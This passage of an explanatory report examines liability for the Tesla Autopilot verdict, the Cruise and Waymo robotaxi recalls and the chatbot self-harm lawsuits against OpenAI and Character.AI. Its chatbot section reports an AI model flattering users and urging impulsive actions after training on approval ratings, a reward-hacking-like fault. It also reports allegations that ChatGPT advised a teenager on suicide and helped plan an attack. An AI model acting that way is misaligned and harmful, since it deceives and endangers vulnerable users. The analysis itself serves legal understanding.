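The warning claim depended on whether Tesla had told drivers enough about the car it built, not on whether it should have built the car differently, which is the issue in a design claim. Tesla argued that everybody knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road, and the law requires no warning of an obvious danger. Bloom thought the danger at issue was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that a jury could find this danger was not obvious given Tesla's own statements about Autopilot's abilities.

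The manual's warnings appeared clear, but McGee had never read them. In Florida that normally defeats a failure-to-warn claim, because he would not have read better wording either. The claim survived because an expert for the plaintiffs said drivers would struggle to find the warnings in the manual, which was available on the car's touchscreen. If so, Tesla may have been responsible for McGee's failure to read them. Bloom also noted that the messages on the display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel without mentioning injury or death, so they were closer to instructions than to warnings.

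The manual clearly stated that Autosteer was unsuitable for roads like this one. That helped Tesla against the claim that it had failed to warn drivers, but hurt it on the other claim, because it showed Tesla knew that Autosteer could operate on roads where it should not.

Bloom dismissed two further claims before the trial. The plaintiffs suggested that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects, but they had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. Their claim for negligent misrepresentation failed because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said.

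### How the jury reached $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). McGee was not a defendant and had settled with the plaintiffs separately, Parameter's *Tesla TSLA Stock Federal Judge Upholds $243M Autopilot Crash Verdict* reports. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

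Compensatory damages make up for the victims' losses, and Tesla had to pay only its share of them. That share was about $43 million, which implies total losses of roughly $130 million. The jurors put Angulo's losses at $70 million, more than the $54 million the plaintiffs had asked for. The rest of the total was for Benavides's death.

The jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant and deter others. McGee's share of the fault did not reduce that amount because the punitive damages concerned only Tesla's conduct. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence for such an award. That standard of proof is higher than for the rest of a civil case but lower than in a criminal trial. For a carmaker, the conduct must show a "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter".

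A pure oversight could not meet the standard for punitive damages. Before the trial, Bloom allowed that claim to proceed because the NTSB had warned Tesla about unsuitable roads and Tesla had not blocked Autopilot on them, though it could have. The jury applied a test close to criminal recklessness, but the case was a civil one against a company, so the jury ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs rather than convicting it.

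The finding is open to doubt. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom distinguished that case because its record contained no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger or that other carmakers had avoided it. Tesla says the two records were materially identical. Its strongest argument is that almost all carmakers let drivers choose where to use such systems, a practice that is hard to equate with manslaughter. The plaintiffs answer that other carmakers had not recorded McGee's 23 strikeouts or sold their systems as "Autopilot".

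Tesla has also won before a jury. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* contrasts *Benavides* with the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, which ended in California in October 2023. The driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla bore no blame. In *Benavides*, the victims were bystanders who had made no decision about the car. Two trials with different facts cannot show which difference mattered, but jurors may be more willing to divide the blame when the person seeking compensation did nothing wrong.

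### The appeal

On 29 August 2025 Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It complained that the plaintiffs had distracted the jury with Musk's predictions, other crashes and accusations that Tesla had hidden data. Bloom refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

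Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the driver was primarily responsible. But a company can cause a smaller part of an accident and still have acted recklessly. The case was still pending on 9 July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce last updated *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

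The three states want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The limit depends on which compensatory figure the court triples. Tesla argues that Florida's cap applies to its own share, $43 million, which would limit punitive damages to $129 million. If the cap applied to the victims' total losses of about $130 million, the limit would be about $390 million and the punitive award would stand. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to no more than its share of the compensatory damages.

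| Possible result | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $43 million | $200 million | $243 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $43 million | $129 million | $172 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $43 million | $43 million | $86 million |
| No punitive damages | $43 million | None | $43 million |
| Tesla not liable | None | None | Nothing |

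In the three middle rows, Tesla would pay less, but the finding that its product was defective would stand. Other carmakers would learn whether they must design for drivers like McGee only from a ruling on liability. Florida's legislature could also change the rules for later cases. A bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but the sponsor can file it again, according to Electrek.

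## Robotaxi failures treated as safety defects and recalled

The Miami jury found Tesla's product defective more than six years after the crash. Federal vehicle-safety law can deal with a dangerous design within weeks, and before it injures anyone, because manufacturers must report and repair such defects even if nobody sues. Two driverless taxi companies, Cruise and Waymo, have gone through this procedure for cars that had no driver to blame. A Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023, and Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026.

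### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The car braked hard and steered right but still ran her over. It stopped, then drove forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath.

The car moved the second time because of a rule in Cruise's software. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software either kept a car in place after a collision or pulled it out of traffic, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. In this case, the software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact and pulled the car over.

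Exponent, an outside engineering firm, found that the car had accurately detected both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). She then fell out of view of its laser sensor, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car had also misjudged its own position. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, so pulling over could achieve very little.

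Cruise's designers had apparently not planned for a person lying under the car. A rule that kept the car still whenever a tracked pedestrian disappeared during a collision would probably have prevented the dragging. Road tests were unlikely to reveal the gap. Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Test cars would have needed to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering one. But the designers could have foreseen the situation without that testing, since a struck pedestrian can obviously end up under the car.

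Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. NHTSA, the car safety regulator, had meanwhile opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars drove carefully enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's closing summary, *Automated Driving System* (2025), Cruise identified 2,759 relevant reports, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those were collisions, and three caused injuries. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025 because Cruise had filed the recall and then gone out of business. The recall covered only what the cars did after a collision, so the summary leaves open whether they drove carefully enough around pedestrians.

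### The Waymo cars that made way for school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading. Waymo's cars generally stopped, but some then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the failure to two features that were each reasonable on their own. The software had long contained a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A new version, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the road. The designers had not ensured that the requirement to stay stopped took priority over the rule against blocking.

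| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most Waymo cars have the new version |
| 22 September | First known violation caused by it |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix in every affected car |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall report covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a loading bus in Austin, Texas |
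| 25 March | Another car does the same |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

In its recall report, Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. NHTSA began its investigation with a single incident. Because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, NHTSA inferred in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that earlier violations were likely.

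### What recall law requires

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 covers any defect in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. A manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must report it to NHTSA within five working days. It must also notify owners and provide a free remedy. If the manufacturer does nothing, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall.

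These duties apply to driving software as well as to cars. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a 2024 settlement with Cruise, classifies an automated driving system as "motor vehicle equipment" and Cruise as its manufacturer. NHTSA can also demand information. In December 2025 it sent Waymo twelve sets of questions and warned that failing to answer could cost up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

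A vehicle can be defective under the Act even if its designers were careful, because the test is how it performs. No one has to have been injured, because the Act's purpose is to prevent injuries. In a series of cases against General Motors in the 1970s, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a significant number of failures in normal use can establish a defect, even if the government cannot identify the engineering cause. This helps regulators deal with learned software, whose failures are often easier to count than to explain.

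Someone still has to weigh the danger to decide whether it is "unreasonable", as under Hand's formula. But NHTSA can use the probability of harm as it appears after the failures, without having to reconstruct what a careful designer would have estimated before release. A person injured by the same fault would still have to satisfy one of the civil tests that the Tesla jury applied.

Software recalls seldom require a visit to a garage. Waymo owned all the affected cars, so it had nobody to notify, and it had updated them three weeks before it filed its report. Cruise had already suspended its driverless fleet and only had to install the update before resuming. In such cases the recall mainly creates a public record that describes the defect and a remedy the regulator can later check. NHTSA evidently wanted that record. In a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the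 head of its defects office asked Waymo whether it planned to file a recall for the fix. Waymo's safety board decided to do so eight days later. Waymo described the recall as "voluntary", which was true only in the sense that NHTSA had not ordered it.

### Violations after the fix

The Austin school district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove past a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. The update didn't reach the last of the fleet until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had it yet. The five violations are therefore stronger evidence that the assurance was wrong than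 that the fix failed.

By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). At least one of the later ones had a different cause. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), on 12 January the car stopped correctly, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

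This was another false assumption about a human safeguard. Passing a school bus can kill a child, and waiting for it delays a passenger by only a minute or two, so one mistaken answer should not have been enough to send the car forward. Waymo had reason to examine this arrangement, because NHTSA had asked about the role of remote assistants at school buses in the first question of its December letter.

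Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). He may be right, but the comparison requires knowing how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus as well as how many violations they committed. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

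On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, which checks whether a remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and will also examine what caused the later incidents. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The agency is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March.

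Most of the violations came after the fix, which may make the fix look less effective than it was. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between then and the query. If violations had fallen to a quarter of their earlier weekly rate, about half of the total would still have come after the fix. The figure is therefore consistent with a fix that partly worked, but not with one that solved the problem.

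The NTSB, which cannot order a recall, has not finished its own inquiry. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months from January 2026. NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a Santa Monica school that January.

### What Cruise left out of its report

Cruise faced a criminal charge over what it had told NHTSA, not how the car had behaved. In October 2023, operators of automated cars had to report certain crashes within a day and update the report on the tenth day. The report had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash.

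The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* sets out the facts that Cruise accepted. On the morning after the crash, employees described it to NHTSA by videoconference without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report that afternoon and its ten-day report. It first described the dragging in an update on 3 November, a month after the crash.

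Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. In November 2024 they reached a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they will not pursue the charge if the company keeps to the terms for three years. Cruise admitted the offence and agreed to:

- pay a $500,000 fine;
- cooperate with government investigations;
- set up a safety compliance programme;
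- report to the prosecutors every year on its progress.

No court tested whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that had reviewed the affair earlier, concluded that the evidence so far did not establish such an intention. NHTSA received the full video on the day of the first report, which makes it less likely that Cruise was trying to hide what the video showed. However, the form expressly asked for details of what happened after the crash, and Cruise had ten days to notice that it had omitted the most serious ones. Its admission settles the legal position but doesn't prove intent, because companies also make admissions to avoid a trial.

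Cruise also paid civil penalties over the same omission. Its settlement with NHTSA cost $1.5 million and required regular reports on software updates and traffic violations. California's utilities regulator fined it $112,500 over allegations of a cover-up, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. With the criminal fine, the penalties totaled about $2.1 million, all for reporting failures. The recall itself carried no fine, but the state had also revoked Cruise's permit.

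Prosecutors had used the same approach against General Motors, Cruise's owner, over an ignition switch linked to 15 deaths. GM admitted in its agreement that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA and had misled customers about it, the U.S. Attorney's Office in Manhattan announced. Such cases are much easier to prove than criminal negligence in a design, because a prosecutor can compare a report with a video and does not need to show what a reasonable engineer would have foreseen. There is also good reason to punish false reports severely, because NHTSA learns about most software faults from the companies that wrote the software, and recall law cannot work if they leave things out. Britain has created specific offences for self-driving companies that make false reports or withhold information.

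### Whether recalls suit faults that appear only in use

Recall law has a clear advantage over a lawsuit when nobody noticed the oversight before release. Waymo's fix reached its whole fleet eight weeks after the first known violation, and nobody had to decide whether the engineers should have predicted the problem. A court could not have acted so quickly, and it might never have heard the case without an injured claimant.

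The procedure is weaker at establishing the full extent of a problem, because the manufacturer writes the description of the defect. Waymo described one faulty interaction between two features, and its remedy may well have fixed that, but parents in Austin were worried about cars passing school buses for any reason, including a remote assistant's mistake. Cruise's recall was also narrower than NHTSA's concern about pedestrians. The new query is an improvement because it covers the causes of the later incidents, whatever they turn out to be. Neither company's recall report explains why testing missed the fault, which other designers would most need to know.

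Filing a recall also does not take cars off the road. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving for about eight hours on school days until it could guarantee compliance. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused and said it believed its fixes were sufficient. Traffic fines were too small to be a substitute. If all 19 violations had led to a $300 ticket, the usual amount in Austin, Waymo would have owed $5,700.

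Waymo accepted restrictions in later recalls. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the May 2026 recall of 3,791 vehicles that, on faster roads, might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Unlike the delivery robot in the earlier example, these cars could detect the water. Waymo limited where they operated while it developed a final remedy. It also restricted freeway driving before the June recall over construction zones, until an update was ready. Stopping for eight hours a day would have cost far more than avoiding freeways, but Waymo could have considered a smaller restriction, such as avoiding streets near bus stops when children use them.

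Three Waymo recalls in about six months could be a good or a bad sign, depending on what they were for. The number alone is weak evidence, since a company that reports every fault will have more recalls than one that conceals faults. If monitoring works, one would expect recalls for different hazards, although construction zones are so common on American freeways that Waymo might have been expected to master them before carrying passengers there. Repeated failures around a hazard that the company has declared fixed suggest that it released the fix too early.

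The August release also looks premature, because the new version had a fault that earlier versions had not shown. Releasing it to a few cars first would probably not have helped. Austin had about 1.5 violations a week, so a trial on 5% of the cars there would have produced one roughly every 13 weeks. Testing the new version on recordings of earlier school-bus stops would have been quicker and more likely to expose the fault. Waymo may have done this, but if so the test missed a fault that appeared within days of wide release. In December 2025, after the fix had reached every car, Waymo tested its software on the district's own buses.

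## Chatbots and self-harm

A carmaker that finds a dangerous fault in its driving software must report it to a federal regulator. No American agency runs a similar recall system for chatbots, so when OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of ChatGPT in April 2025, it decided for itself what to do and what to tell the public. Families have since sued OpenAI and a smaller company, Character Technologies, alleging that their chatbots contributed to suicides. Courts must decide whether a chatbot is a product before they can consider whether its design was defective.

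### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions the following Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

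The fault was in the training objective, as in the experiments on reward hacking. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own but together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

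An example with invented figures shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose a user plans to resign tonight and invest all their savings in a friend's business. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight given to approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 15% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
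| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

If two changes each add 15 points to the weight of approval, an engineer who tests either one alone will see the candid reply score well above the flattering one. With both changes, the flattering reply scores higher, and training reinforces it.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem, so it was badly suited to detecting the problem. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong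 decision.

OpenAI had also misjudged how people would use ChatGPT. It wrote afterwards that they had started using it for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. Flattery matters much more in that kind of advice than in help with a spreadsheet.

A claimant could make a strong initial case for negligence over this update, because OpenAI knew of the risk and could have delayed the release until it had written a test. But the claimant would have to have been harmed by the update during the few days it was in use. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old at the centre of the best-known case, died on 11 April 2025, almost two weeks before the release, so OpenAI's account is no evidence that the update contributed to his death. The account is more useful to his family as evidence that staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o while the release process still had no test for it. The families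 still have to prove that the versions their relatives used had the same fault, and that it contributed to the harm.

### When a chatbot counts as a product

The first important ruling came in a case against Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people talk with fictional characters that imitate human behaviour. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. According to Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, she alleged that he became addicted to the app, that his mental health declined, and that he died by suicide less than a year after he began using it. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

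The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that American courts had treated software as a service for decades and handled disputes mainly through contract law. Courts had also generally refused to treat ideas and words as products.

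On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app itself and not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had alleged that the company:

- gave the characters human mannerisms;
- did not confirm users' ages;
- did not let users exclude indecent content;
- provided no way to report problems.

Conway accepted that the conversations themselves may have harmed the boy, but reasoned that they were possible only because of these alleged defects.

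This distinction works well for the age check, which has nothing to do with what a character says. It works less well for human mannerisms, because they consist largely of words, and the company could remove them only by making its characters speak differently. A court could address this by examining the training objective or the instructions that shape every conversation, instead of particular sentences. OpenAI's added reward signal, for example, was an engineering decision that affected all its users, and nobody at the company had wanted to tell people their bad plans were good.

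The defendants also relied on the First Amendment, comparing the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls her decision to leave the question open a "punt".

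The comparison with music and films is weaker for a chatbot, which composes its replies for one person and can respond to signs that this person is in danger. The free speech argument still makes it awkward for plaintiffs to prove that a company carefully designed a character's personality. Such proof strengthens the case that the company is at fault, but it also makes the character look more like something its makers wanted to express, and so easier to defend as speech than a personality that arose by accident.

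Conway let most of the other claims proceed too. She found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants allegedly knew of the risk, released the app anyway and could control the danger. Google could be liable as a component maker, since Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology and essential infrastructure. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Futurism reported.

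The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it contributed to the boy's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Courts in California can follow her ruling but don't have to.

### The California cases

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to Tyson & Mendes, a defence law firm. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that over several months ChatGPT gave their son advice on suicide, helped him write a note and kept him from turning to his family and friends, as Arshad (2025) reported in Fortune.

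On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy placed this case and 11 others under joint management (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a new judge took charge, which delayed any ruling on whether the complaints were legally sound. By 1 December, 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, almost a year after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update.

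Five of the first eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In the other three, the plaintiffs sued over their own psychological injuries. The European Union's new product liability directive expressly covers this type of harm if it is medically recognised.

The plaintiffs' lawyers attack five features of ChatGPT's design. The table adds an obvious alternative to each, with the main difficulty it would face.

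| Feature attacked | A possible safer design | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and agreement | Test for sycophancy and delay release if the model fails | The family must show that the version used had this fault |
| Memory that stores intimate details | Leave it off unless the user turns it on | Memory is useful for many harmless tasks |
| Human mannerisms | A plainer style | It changes what the chatbot says, so it is closer to speech |
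| Encouragement to keep talking | Fewer follow-up questions and more suggestions to take a break | Follow-up questions also help people get better answers |
| Availability at all hours | Time limits | Somebody in distress at night may have nobody else to ask |

The first alternative has the best evidence that it is feasible, because OpenAI already had a less sycophantic version and restored it in about a day. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases. Constant availability is the weakest complaint, because telephone helplines are also always available, and how the chatbot responds at four in the morning matters more than whether it is available then.

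The Raines also asked for age checks, parental controls and a system that automatically ends conversations about self-harm. How well such a system works depends on how accurately it detects danger and on what it does next. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users are in danger, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 people correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so about eleven out of twelve alarms would be false. That is acceptable if the chatbot responds by giving a helpline number and refusing to discuss methods, but it would be a serious problem if every alarm sent the police to somebody's home. Ending the conversation falls between the two, because it prevents further harmful replies but may leave a person alone at a bad moment.

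National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises a more general difficulty for claimants who propose a safer design, because nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular line of programming, and AI developers say they do not know exactly why their models choose certain words. This is a good reason not to require an explanation of each sentence. It is less of a problem when the claimant proposes a test, a default setting or a training signal, because experts can compare how often a model gives dangerous replies with and without it.

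California law also makes the plaintiffs' task easier than the Restatement would. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A claimant can instead rely on the consumer-expectations test, as in Florida. The Raines do so, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test seems well suited to their case, because jurors can decide without expert testimony whether a homework aid should advise a teenager on suicide.

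### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its court filings. If Schulman agrees, the families would lose their strict liability claims and the advantage that *Barker* gives them, but they could still sue for negligence. In 2023 a California court ruled that social media platforms were not products but let a negligence claim against them proceed. In March 2026 a jury found that Instagram and YouTube had been negligently designed and run, and that this was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service therefore affects who has to prove what more than whether OpenAI can be liable.

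A federal judge handling other social media cases took an intermediate position by asking whether each disputed function resembled a product, rather than classifying whole platforms. This approach might treat ChatGPT's parental controls and memory settings as products and leave the style of its replies to negligence law.

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and blamed his misuse of the chatbot. It pointed out that its terms barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times.

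The argument about misuse has the same weakness as Tesla's argument about its driver, because teenagers predictably ignore terms of use. It is less certain whether OpenAI should have foreseen that a student would come to confide in his study aid. The company wrote in May 2025 that it had not seen as much use for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and Adam started using ChatGPT in the intervening year. But by October 2024 Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI had publicised the danger of teenagers growing attached to chatbots, which counts against OpenAI on this point.

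The 100 referrals could also help either side. They support OpenAI's claim that its safeguards were working and that Adam was repeatedly told where to find help. But they suggest that the software detected the danger many times and continued the conversation, much as Tesla's software kept letting an inattentive driver turn Autopilot back on.

Causation is probably OpenAI's best defence. Suicide usually has several causes, and American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide, although there are exceptions. The families have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial cause, but it need not be the only one. Their evidence is unusually detailed because the conversations survive in full. The complaint about the death of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, quotes messages from the morning he died in which the chatbot affirmed his decision. But a transcript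 shows only what somebody typed into one app, and jurors would have to judge what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently.

AI companies may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from civil claims over content that other people provide. This defence looks weaker for a chatbot than for a social network, because the company's own model writes the replies.

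The available rulings have not settled these questions. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg allowed a federal case over a murder-suicide to continue alongside a similar one in state court, as reported in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He decided only that the state case might not resolve the federal one. The name of the California proceedings, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, though some lawyers have treated it as significant.

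### Crimes inside civil claims

Four of the first eight California cases use a doctrine called negligence per se, under which breaking a law meant to prevent a certain kind of harm can itself establish carelessness. They rely on the California law that makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, and one also relies on the crime of manslaughter. Three lawsuits filed in October 2026 similarly combine product liability and negligence with allegations of manslaughter and of deliberately aiding suicide, according to *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026). These are civil claims, so no prosecutor is involved and the families have to meet only the civil standard of proof.

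The claim about aiding suicide requires proof that the company acted "deliberately," which is hard to show if the harm came from an oversight. By OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update, its engineers failed to notice what they had trained, which would not amount to deliberately encouraging suicide. The families' lawyers say OpenAI deliberately chose intimacy over safety, but even if it did, choosing a design that makes users attached to a chatbot is different from wanting any of them to die. Manslaughter fits better because it can rest on criminal negligence. An ordinary design defect claim avoids the issue, since a jury can find a design defective whether the company chose the dangerous feature or overlooked it.

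### Florida's civil suit and criminal investigation

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, instead accuses OpenAI of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. It alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as reliable and as safe for teenagers while knowing of its dangers. The state wants a court to stop these practices and to hold Altman personally liable, partly because he allegedly chose which features went into production.

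A consumer protection claim avoids two of the families' main difficulties. The law covers services as well as products, and the state can show that advertising was misleading without proving that a conversation caused a particular death. But an oversight is not in itself a deception, so Florida's case depends on what OpenAI promised. An assurance to parents that teenagers can use the app safely is specific enough to be shown false, while the statement that safety is "core to our mission" is closer to a boast and harder to test.

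Eight more states filed similar suits on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). These states also mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Nine state courts were then due to consider many of the same claims in parallel, and they may reach different conclusions.

Florida's attorney general had opened a separate criminal investigation by 1 May 2026 into ChatGPT's possible role in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). The widow of a man killed in the shooting has also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's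 Crimes*.

The civil complaint alleges that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted". Aiding and abetting is also the most obvious theory of criminal guilt, since someone who helps another person commit a crime can be guilty of the same crime. But an accomplice must generally intend to help, and ChatGPT cannot be an accomplice because the law does not regard it as a person. Prosecutors would therefore need to find people at OpenAI who knew what the gunman was planning and wanted to help him, which seems very unlikely.

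Manslaughter by culpable negligence would be a more realistic charge, because prosecutors would have to prove reckless disregard for human life but not that anyone wanted the shooting. Florida uses the same standard for punitive damages, and the Tesla jury found that it was met. A pure oversight would not meet that standard, so the case would depend on whether prosecutors could show from internal records that staff had seen ChatGPT help users plan violence and released it unchanged.

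### How jurors might divide the blame

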